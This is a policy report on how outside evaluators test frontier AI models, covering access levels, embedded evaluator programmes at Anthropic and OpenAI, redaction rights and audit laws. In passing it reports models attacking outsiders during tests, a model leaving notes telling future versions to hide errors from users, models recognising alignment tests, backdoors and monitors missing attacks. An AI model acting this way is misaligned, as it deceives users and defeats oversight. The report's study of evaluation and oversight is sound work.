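| Access that outlasts the test | Changing internals, connected tools, the computers that run the model | Accounts that expire automatically |

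The report rates permission to change a model as the riskiest kind of access, yet its table of protections has no entry for it. To address part of this risk, the evaluator should work on a separate copy of the model, which the developer should delete afterwards, so that no changes reach the public version.

The report treats real-world misuse, which it calls weaponisation, as a possible outcome of the other dangers. A dishonest evaluator could use a model without safeguards to plan a real cyberattack. This requires only the ability to send queries, which Hurel and colleagues rate among the least risky kinds of access overall, but their ratings don't distinguish between models with and without safeguards. The risk of misuse can be high when there is no risk of theft, as when an evaluator queries a helpful-only model, and the reverse may be true when an evaluator studies the activations of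 a weak model. Developers should therefore assess the depth of access and the danger of the model separately.

The RUSI report appeared in May 2026, before that summer's incidents became public, and it focuses on what people might do, deliberately or by mistake. Its protections would help stop an evaluator from leaking a model, but they would do less to stop a model from attacking outsiders during an authorised test.

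### Supervised rooms, remote access and sealed computers

An evaluator can study a model closely without having a copy of its weights. The developer can keep the model on its own computers and let the evaluator request activations or fine-tuning remotely, through an interface that records every request. If ten evaluators each hold a copy and each has a 1% chance of losing it in a given year, the chance of at least one loss is about 10%. Remote access avoids this risk because it creates no extra copies. A thief could still steal an evaluator's login and, with patience, use the model's answers and probabilities to work out part of its design. Limits on what evaluators can request would reduce this risk.

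Source code, training records and internal messages are harder to provide through an interface. Brundage and colleagues suggest methods from company mergers, in which a small team examines a rival's secrets in a closed environment and takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Charnock and colleagues mention supervised reading rooms and escorts, which other industries already use.

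METR and Redwood Research worked under close supervision during their pilot review at OpenAI. According to Soni and Mehraj, each sent one researcher, who could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, whose company-issued devices never left the building. They still found several new vulnerabilities, so evaluators can do useful work under these restrictions. But researchers remember what they saw, and companies fear that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. An evaluator who works for several developers might do so without meaning to. Using different people for each developer would help if there were enough of them.

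Supervision also lets the developer watch the evaluator. A developer that sees the test questions can train its next model on them, which would make later scores meaningless. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a pilot that hid the test questions from Google and the model's weights from the evaluators. Researchers tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with private questions from a safety benchmark called AILuminate. They ran the model inside a secure enclave, a part of a computer that keeps data encrypted in memory so that even the machine's operator can't read it.

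Double-blind testing solves a real problem, but the pilot used one of Google's smaller models and a set of prompts, which is much simpler than a cyber range. The evaluators also couldn't see inside the model. Hiding dangerous tests from the developer also creates a risk, because a developer that can't read the queries can't notice when an evaluator's agent starts attacking a real company. Double-blind testing therefore suits question-and-answer tests better than tests of agents with internet access.

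### Is more access always better?

Deeper access can uncover faults that queries alone would probably miss. One example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a secret trigger. An evaluator could send millions of ordinary queries without hitting the trigger. So extra time or documents are not a full substitute for access to the model's internals.

Much of the evidence for white-box methods comes from models anyone can download. In January, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried them on a closed model. That may soon change, since the research company Goodfire has agreed to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

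Extra access is also useless to an evaluator who has no time to use it. Mother Jones reports that the investigators of the Hugging Face attack began with two days on site and, even after two return visits, had more material than they could read. A developer could technically satisfy a demand for openness by handing over 10,000 documents and asking for a report four days later. An evaluator with one week would often do better with a version of the model without safeguards and a short description of the developer's best prompts than with full access to the model's activations.

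Information can also make an evaluator less independent. An evaluator that reads the developer's results first may stop testing once its own results match, or may copy a flawed method. It could avoid this by running its own tests first, then asking for the developer's results so it can explain any differences.

Deep access may favour large firms with secure buildings and compliance departments. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with access comparable to an employee's. But two nonprofits got deep access at OpenAI by sending one person each, because OpenAI supplied the building and devices. Large firms have the biggest advantage when evaluators must keep sensitive material on their own systems.

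Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. At that price, one AAL-2 audit a year at each of five developers would cost at least $5 million. That is a small sum for the developers, but a small evaluator could struggle to cover months of salaries before being paid.

### Which tests need which access

Charnock and colleagues base the level of access mainly on how big an advance a new model is, which nobody can be sure of before testing it. The purpose of the test is a better starting point, and the table suggests which level of access might suit each purpose.

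| Purpose of the test | Access needed | What matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a minor update still refuses dangerous requests | AL1 | The version the public will get, with safeguards on |
| The most a model can do in biology or cyberattack | AL1, plus the developer's best prompts and tools | A version without safeguards, and time to improve the set-up |
| Whether filters withstand determined attackers | AL2 | The filters' responses to each attempt |
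| A model that users can download or fine-tune | AL2 | Fine-tuning, because attackers will be able to do it too |
| Whether a model hides its abilities or aims | AL2, and AL3 if doubts remain | Written reasoning, checkpoints, training records and activations |
| How a company uses its models internally, or why an incident happened | AAL-2 | Logs, source code and free choice of whom to interview |

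By this reckoning, most tests of dangerous capabilities require a version of the model without safeguards, access to its reasoning, honest answers about the set-up, and about a month, but not white-box access. Developers could provide all of this without giving anyone access to the weights, and the shortage of time is probably the easiest problem to fix.

Questions about a model's aims are harder to answer, because a model that recognises a test can give reassuring answers. METR thinks outside researchers who run experiments on unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee doing similar work. A developer and an evaluator could start with less access and agree in advance on what would justify more. For example, such an agreement could have given Apollo Research access to GPT-5.5's activations and two more weeks when it found signs that the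 model could recognise an alignment test.

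## Who controls what evaluators may publish?

Until the autumn of 2026, developers often had final approval over what their evaluators could publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's communications and legal teams required review and approval of the post. METR and Redwood Research had even less freedom in their pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring that summer. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. Soni and Mehraj report that the two nonprofits could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, which left readers of the summary unable to judge how much was missing.

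Evaluators could still publish blunt criticism. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's risk report on automated AI research and found that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion. But if a developer has to approve each post, readers don't learn about the ones it refused.

### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, who would check that it follows its stated safety practices. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence", according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation carried by The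 Indian Express. The White House accord that followed listed independent evaluation among its four safety measures but didn't specify how to conduct it, so developers and evaluators had to work out the terms in private.

Two unnamed people told Reuters that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. METR and Redwood had no right to disclose this in the summer pilot, so OpenAI's policy was either new or had exceptions.

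### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on 15 October. Reuters reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture (their internal design). Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

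METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto these assessments but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can question those redactions publicly without revealing the redacted material.

Most of Anthropic's other evaluators will have less freedom. The company is developing three tiers:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
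- Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.
- Those in the third tier have employee-like access and similar publication rights to the second. METR is the only one so far.

SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and publication rights afterwards. Anthropic's general reason for approving reports by new evaluators is that these evaluators need time to learn how its models work and to build a working relationship. That reason is weak here because SecureBio had already published a pilot review of the previous risk report. Biology reports can contain dangerous details, but a right to redact them would address that risk. The arrangement also puts SecureBio on a kind of probation,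 since the company it is reviewing will decide whether to give it more access and publication rights.

### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Each has a separate job:

- Apollo Research will examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. It will publish two reports.
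- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It can query checkpoints from that run and read the monitoring records. A second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on the two sides agreeing a scope.
- Transluce will assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The two organisations intend to do a longer assessment in early 2027.
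- Goodfire will analyse the insides of models during training. ITPro reports that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish what it finds.

Goodfire's job looks closer to consultancy than to outside scrutiny. Zvi, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, compares it to contract work.

The table compares the METR arrangement at Anthropic with the two OpenAI arrangements whose terms are clearest. Mother Jones points out that OpenAI promised METR only "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements", without defining them. The magazine found Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four.

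| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | A team that OpenAI must approve |
| Duration | Ongoing, by Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Systems open | Much the same as for Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, checkpoints, code, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models with their reasoning, selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
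| Interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names | Researchers whom OpenAI approves in advance |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in narrow categories, and METR can challenge them publicly | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, and Apollo can explain their effect | OpenAI can request them for non-public information, and Transluce can say if they affected its conclusions |
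| Who decides on release | METR | Apollo, with limits on using what staff say | Transluce, except for results on internal-only models |

OpenAI "requests" redactions where Anthropic "requires" them, but the difference is probably small in practice, because Transluce warns that OpenAI's requests could prevent it from sharing the full evidence for its claims. The permitted grounds for redaction matter more. Anthropic's categories are narrow, whereas OpenAI's "non-public information" could describe almost everything an embedded evaluator sees. OpenAI did agree with Apollo not to request a redaction simply because a finding was unfavourable.

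Transluce's agreement also prevents it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Outsiders can't study those models, so the public loses much of what it could gain from having an evaluator inside OpenAI. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside management will read them. The public would learn more if the ban on publishing results about a model ended when OpenAI released it.

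An unusual rule bars Apollo from publishing what an OpenAI employee tells it in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests that the statement is true or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the logs. Without such evidence, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the statement, and if OpenAI declined, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions. The rule has a sensible purpose, since employees can be wrong and a formal statement makes the company answerable for its accuracy. But Apollo will have the most trouble publishing facts that were never written down, which may include the most embarrassing ones.

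### Why a trade secret can also be safety evidence

Many of a developer's most valuable secrets concern how it trains its models, and many safety problems also start in training. OpenAI has published findings that GPT-5.6 Sol began, during training, to leave instructions advising its future versions to hide errors from the user, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An evaluator investigating such behavior would want to know what the training rewarded. If the model scored better when nobody noticed its mistakes, the scoring rule would be the best evidence of the cause. Competitors would also want to see that rule, because a good one is expensive to develop.

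Model architecture, which Anthropic withholds from METR, is a less obvious example. Developers monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning. If a new design let a model do more of its thinking before it wrote anything, developers would see less of it. An evaluator might discover this by experiment, but one who knew the design would know to look for it.

Evaluators can often avoid the conflict by giving a range instead of an exact figure, or by describing a training method in general terms. The developer, which has an interest in the outcome, still decides whether the less specific version reveals too much.

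Reuters reported that the companies have discussed ways to keep embedded staff from taking secrets to rivals, including having employees watch them at work and barring them from working at two developers at once. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock et al.) suggests similar protections, including limits on what evaluators can take off the premises and a cooling-off period before they work elsewhere. These protections weaken the case for tight control over reports, because they reduce the risk of evaluators revealing secrets in conversation at a rival's office, and reports are already checked for secrets before publication.

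### How a challengeable redaction works

Suppose METR writes in a draft report that a monitor missed 31 of 200 simulated attacks because it doesn't read files in a certain shared folder. The developer objects that naming the folder would help an attacker and removes the explanation. METR then publishes the figure, notes that the developer removed the explanation on security grounds, and states whether it considers the missing part important. If the developer has already fixed the flaw, METR can add that it sees no good reason for the redaction, but it still can't reveal the explanation.

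Challenging a redaction doesn't restore the text, but it lets journalists, customers or legislators know what to ask the developer about. A company that removes embarrassing findings may therefore draw more attention to them. Without the right to challenge, readers may be unable to tell a heavily censored report from a complete one.

METR already uses a short version of this. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with an assurance that the text marks any redaction important to its conclusions. The Hugging Face report later gave a similar assurance.

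The obvious weakness is that nobody independent settles disputes over redactions. If METR calls a redaction unjustified and Anthropic calls it essential, the public has to decide whom to believe without seeing the passage. Before the work begins, the two sides could appoint an independent person to read disputed passages and publish a verdict within a fixed time.

Developers can also influence a report in ways that redaction rights don't cover. METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by the findings, but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They may well have been right to consider that risk.

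### Five conditions for a credible programme

On 18 September, six days after the pledges, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter setting out five minimum conditions for embedded evaluations. The conditions are independent evaluators with full editorial control, several organisations with different expertise, transparency, protection from retaliation, and the same access as a highly privileged employee. More than 200 people had signed the letter by mid-October, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

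The letter is more specific about transparency than either company's pledge. It says evaluators should be able to speak to the company's board promptly and without filtering. Developers should have a limited time to make redactions, and should make them only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.

| Condition | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's programme |
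|---|---|---|
| Independence and editorial control | Largely met | Partly met, since some results can't be published |
| Several evaluators with different expertise | Not yet met at the deepest level of access | Largely met, with four organisations |
| Transparency | Largely met on redactions, less clear on access to the board | Partly met, with a route to a board committee for Transluce |
| Protection from retaliation | No reported protection against lawsuits | No reported protection against lawsuits |
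| Access of a privileged employee | Nearly met, except for architecture | Not met |

Independence also depends on the evaluators. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR takes no compensation for this work, and Transluce is taking none for its pilot, though both use computing resources that developers provide. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators that hold its shares or receive its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. The letter would also rule out evaluators that do other significant business with the developer, which would seem to exclude Accenture and its AI business, Faculty.

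Both programmes look weakest on protection from retaliation. Money is less of a worry for METR, which raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, but a smaller evaluator that lost access could lose its purpose.

Anthropic does better on depth and OpenAI on breadth. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also covers several subjects from the letter, such as dispute resolution, conflict disclosures and responsible disclosure periods.

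METR added its own proposals on 14 October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. In a related proposal on assessing alignment, it described a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, with access to training code and simulation tools. Anthropic's terms come close to this, though it isn't clear whether staff can speak to METR in confidence. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement with METR is "less expansive" than the alignment proposal. Its terms for Apollo also conflict with private interviews, because if an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

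Evaluators have little bargaining power over any of this. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs Transluce, signed the letter in a personal capacity. Two months later, Transluce accepted terms that it says are "not comparable" to employee-like access. It will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. Accepting the terms and disclosing their limits seems better than refusing to take part, which would have left the public with no information, but a developer can keep offering poor terms if evaluators always accept them.

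### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Much of the criticism has been about OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access has "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that none can read Slack, where OpenAI's staff message each other. This matters because messages show who objected to a decision and which warnings people ignored, which formal documents usually leave out.

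The three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn see the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called the promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. The three are in dispute with the company, so they aren't neutral, but Transluce's description of its access supports them on this point.

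OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors would get deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Starting with short pilots is a sensible way to find practical problems, but neither that nor the lack of an agreed standard explains why the terms were so much narrower than Altman's promise. By November, OpenAI could have used the open letter or METR's proposals as a starting point, and Anthropic had offered much broader access a month earlier.

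The four assessors' coverage also has a gap. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments examine at least how the developer monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. OpenAI's assessors will look mainly at alignment and monitoring. None will focus mainly on testing whether agents can get past their restrictions, although that was how the Hugging Face attack began. Zvi adds that nobody will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the purpose Amodei gave for embedding evaluators.

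Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs raises a different objection to Anthropic's programme. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He argues that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established practice. Six people working full time for a quarter of a year supply 78 weeks of work, or 26 weeks for each of the three areas above. In March, one METR employee found several new vulnerabilities in part of Anthropic's monitoring in three weeks. A team of six can therefore find a good deal, but it would be unwise to conclude that a part of the company has no problems because the team doesn't mention any.

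Charnock and colleagues would go further than either programme. They want assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Developers would have to tell the evaluator why they refused any request for information, make a senior employee formally accountable for responding to the findings, and publish which recommendations they intended to adopt. Serious concerns that management left unresolved would go to the board and, if that failed, to a government body. Publishing the response seems especially useful, because a developer can ignore findings even when the evaluator is free to publish them.

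### The first reports

In late November, METR's *Updates* listed no report from either of the new programmes. On 20 October and 5 November, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, but these continued a series of document reviews it began in 2025. On a quarterly schedule, its first report from inside Anthropic would be due in mid-January 2027. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI should end around then.

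Apollo was publicly complaining about its terms by early December. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The article does not make clear whether OpenAI had narrowed the agreement or was reading the original terms strictly. Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding. If the scope is as small as Meinke described, a report that found no problems would provide very little evidence about OpenAI's other models, or even about the rest of that model's training.

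Meinke could say this because Apollo Research had insisted on what it calls "meta-transparency", the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI can still withhold evidence from Apollo's reports, but before the first report appears, readers will know how much Apollo was able to examine.

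## What do laws and public commitments require?

As of late 2026, no US law in force required developers to let outsiders test or audit their models. Apollo Research, for example, had access to OpenAI only through a contract, so it could complain about that access but couldn't demand more. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. In the European Union, a voluntary code commits the developers that sign it to bringing in outside evaluators before a major release.

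| Instrument | Whom it binds | Outside assessment | Who may do it | Applies from | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market | Not expressly required | The developer, or experts whom the Commission appoints | August 2025, enforced from August 2026 | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
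| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | Required before and after release, with exceptions | Evaluators with expertise and information security | As for the Act | The developer must show compliance with the Act some other way |
| California SB 813 | Verification organisations that apply for recognition | None | Organisations that the state designates | Criteria due by January 2028 | Loss of designation |
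| California AB 1405 | Auditors who check compliance with state law | None | Registered auditors | January 2029 | Removal from the register, referral to the attorney general |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of frontier models with revenue above $500 million | Yearly audit | A competent third party without a financial interest | January 2028 | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | None | Not applicable | January 2027 | Action by the attorney general |
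| White House Accord | Six companies, by promise | An external auditor or evaluator | Not specified | September 2026 | No legal penalty |

### The European Union

The AI Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate such a model with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make it misbehave. It must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act doesn't explicitly require outside testing, so a developer with a strong internal team could argue that its own tests are enough.

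However, the Commission can evaluate a model itself and appoint independent experts to do the work, for example when the developer's information is insufficient. This is the only instrument in the table that lets someone other than the developer choose who tests a frontier model.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers that sign the Code of Practice to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to the developers' own tests. These risks always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. Few evaluators cover all four, so a developer will usually need several.

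Developers do not have to sign the Code, and Meta declined to do so in 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show compliance with the Act by other appropriate methods. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the chapter may still shape the minimum standard of practice that people everywhere expect of developers. That seems plausible, since a developer that doesn't sign has to persuade the same officials that its own methods are good enough, and they will probably compare those methods with the Code.

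### When a European developer may do without an outside evaluator

A developer can skip outside evaluation for a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have passed the Code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The developer has to show that:

- it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm
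- the new model scores no higher on simple benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk
- it knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially raise the risk

These conditions should exclude most flagship models, which normally beat their predecessors on benchmarks. A smaller or cheaper version could meet them more easily. The weak point is the word "known" in the Code's last condition, because a developer that hasn't tested for a bad tendency doesn't know about it. In AISI's simulated challenges, Mythos 5 tried to attack outsiders in 60% of runs and Opus 5 in 1%, a difference that a benchmark of hacking skill would not have revealed.

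A developer may also go ahead without external evaluators if it looked for qualified ones early and failed to appoint any. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but the Code doesn't specify how much to allow.

The exception for developers that cannot find an outside evaluator is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but developers could come to rely on it routinely. A search takes 20 business days, and the evaluation takes another 20 if it lasts as long as the Code considers appropriate for most risks, for a total of eight weeks. Leading developers release a model about every two months, so one that starts a new search for each model will always be short of time. A standing agreement with several evaluators would avoid this. The AI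 Office can at least see who relies on the exception, because developers must tell it in their reports why they used no outside evaluator or, if they used one, why they chose it.

### What European evaluators get

After release, developers that sign the Code must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They must also publish their criteria for choosing these evaluators. The duty does not apply if the model counts as similarly safe or safer.

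The Code also bars a developer from retaliating, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow certain rules, and the developer normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings. This gives evaluators a stronger right to publish than most of Anthropic's evaluators have. But the right covers only models on the market, so it wouldn't help Transluce publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

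As a protection for evaluators, the developer may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an outside evaluation without the evaluator's express permission. Without that permission, the developer can't watch for an agent that has left the test range, which is also a drawback of double-blind testing. An evaluator that runs an attacking model should therefore permit safety monitoring in the contract, and limit the permission to that purpose.

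### California recognises auditors but doesn't require audits

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require an audit. In September 2026, the state added two laws about the people who might conduct one.

SB 813 creates a category of recognised assessor called an independent verification organisation. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for who qualifies by 1 January 2028. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess risks, employs technical experts and is free from control by the companies it assesses. An assessor may accept payment from those companies at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. An expert group was due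 to report in November 2026, more than a year before the deadline for the criteria.

No company has to hire a verification organisation. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework". Earlier drafts gave developers a strong incentive to take part. One would have made certification a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later one would have had courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise. The legislature removed both provisions. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a recognised standard is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

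This is better for victims, for the same reasons that a broad safe harbour is premature, but it gives developers less reason to volunteer for assessment. A developer might still pay for one to reassure customers or insurers, or to have evidence in court that it took care, but a developer that expects a bad result probably won't.

Under AB 1405, anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in California must be registered from 1 January 2029. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A biologist who tests whether a model can design a pathogen isn't auditing legal compliance. Most of the high-risk evaluations of 2026 would therefore probably not require registration, even though the organisations that run them most need supervision of their containment.

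For those it covers, the law closes some of the gaps that critics found in AEF-1. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with the company while they work on its audit, and they may not audit their own work. Anyone who had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before auditing it. A draft also barred auditors from taking a job at the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final text doesn't. Licensed accountants can follow their own professional rules instead of these independence rules. The audit report must describe any material gaps in the auditor's access, which would give every registered auditor a version of the right that Apollo had to negotiate.

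### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in early July 2026. Its audit requirement has no equivalent in California or New York, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later, which gives developers time to prepare (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The safety framework that the auditor will check becomes compulsory at the same time (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

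The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which replaced the whole text of the bill in May, requires some AI companies to hire a third-party auditor every year. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The auditor checks whether the company complies with the law's rules on frameworks and public reports. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including access to experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The amendment doesn't define a financial interest, so it's unclear whether a consulting firm that also sells the developer's products could do the audit. A summary of the final bill in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the same main duties as the amendment.

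The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, though the developer can require the auditor to read documents on site and take no notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. State officials can also ask to see the report, but the developer may redact their copy on the same grounds.

The audit checks whether the developer complied with its own framework, and an auditor could complete it without running a model. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A developer that committed to using them "where we consider it useful" might pass even if it rarely considered it useful, because it would have followed its own rule.

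The fines are also small. A first violation costs at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company the law covers. Under the EU's AI Act, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. A developer may worry more about the published report than the fine, because customers and journalists will read it. Publication also makes the Illinois audit useful outside Illinois, since a developer will normally have one framework for the whole country.

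### New York, Congress and the White House

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. It doesn't require an outside audit. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates had wanted outside oversight in the earlier state laws too. In all three states, only the attorney general can enforce these laws. A company attacked by an AI agent can't sue under them, but it may have a claim under ordinary law.

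California, Illinois and New York handle published frameworks and incident reports in similar ways. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three states' laws a de facto national standard, which is fair in those areas. The states don't yet share a standard for outside assessment, since California recognises assessors, Illinois requires audits and New York does neither. Illinois's first audits come a year before California's register, and the register wouldn't cover audits of compliance with Illinois law.

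A bipartisan House bill called the FRONTIER Act would require developers to embed outside evaluators in their development process, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). OpenAI backs the bill. If it passed, evaluators would no longer need an invitation to get access, though its effect would depend heavily on who chose the evaluators and what they could publish. Illinois's amendment lets a developer comply with a designated federal rule instead of the state's, provided that the federal rule is at least roughly as strict and includes independent audits.

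The national commitments are voluntary until Congress acts. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord, which includes working with an external auditor or evaluator. No court can enforce the Accord, and a signatory could hire a friendly consultant for a week and claim to have complied. A company that misled the public about its compliance might face a claim like the one California has brought against OpenAI, but openly leaving the Accord would break no law.

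Nearly 30 countries have also backed a joint statement on independent evaluation. The statement can help a minister who wants to introduce a bill, but it gives evaluators no right of access until governments turn it into law. If several countries accepted the same evaluation, a developer wouldn't have to repeat it in each one. Dozens of countries want mandatory audits, according to a CalMatters story that LAist carried in October.

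### The duties exposed in 2026

The incidents of 2026 showed that someone has to contain a test, notify any outside organisations it affects, and pay for the damage. None of these laws and commitments requires anyone to notify those organisations or divides liability between a developer and an evaluator. At most, they address containment indirectly.

| Instrument | Containment of tests | Notice to affected organisations | Shared liability |
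|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Indirect, through security rules meant to protect the model | None (reports go to authorities) | None |
| California SB 813 | Indirect, since "lapses in cybersecurity" can count against an assessor | None | None |
| California AB 1405 | None | None | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Only if the developer puts it in its framework | None (reports go to the state) | None |
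| New York RAISE Act | None for outside tests | None (reports go to the state) | None |
| White House Accord and joint statement | No enforceable duty | No enforceable duty | No enforceable duty |

The European Commission's chapter requires evaluators to have information security and developers to protect models from theft and unauthorised access. These measures do little to protect uninvolved people from the model itself.

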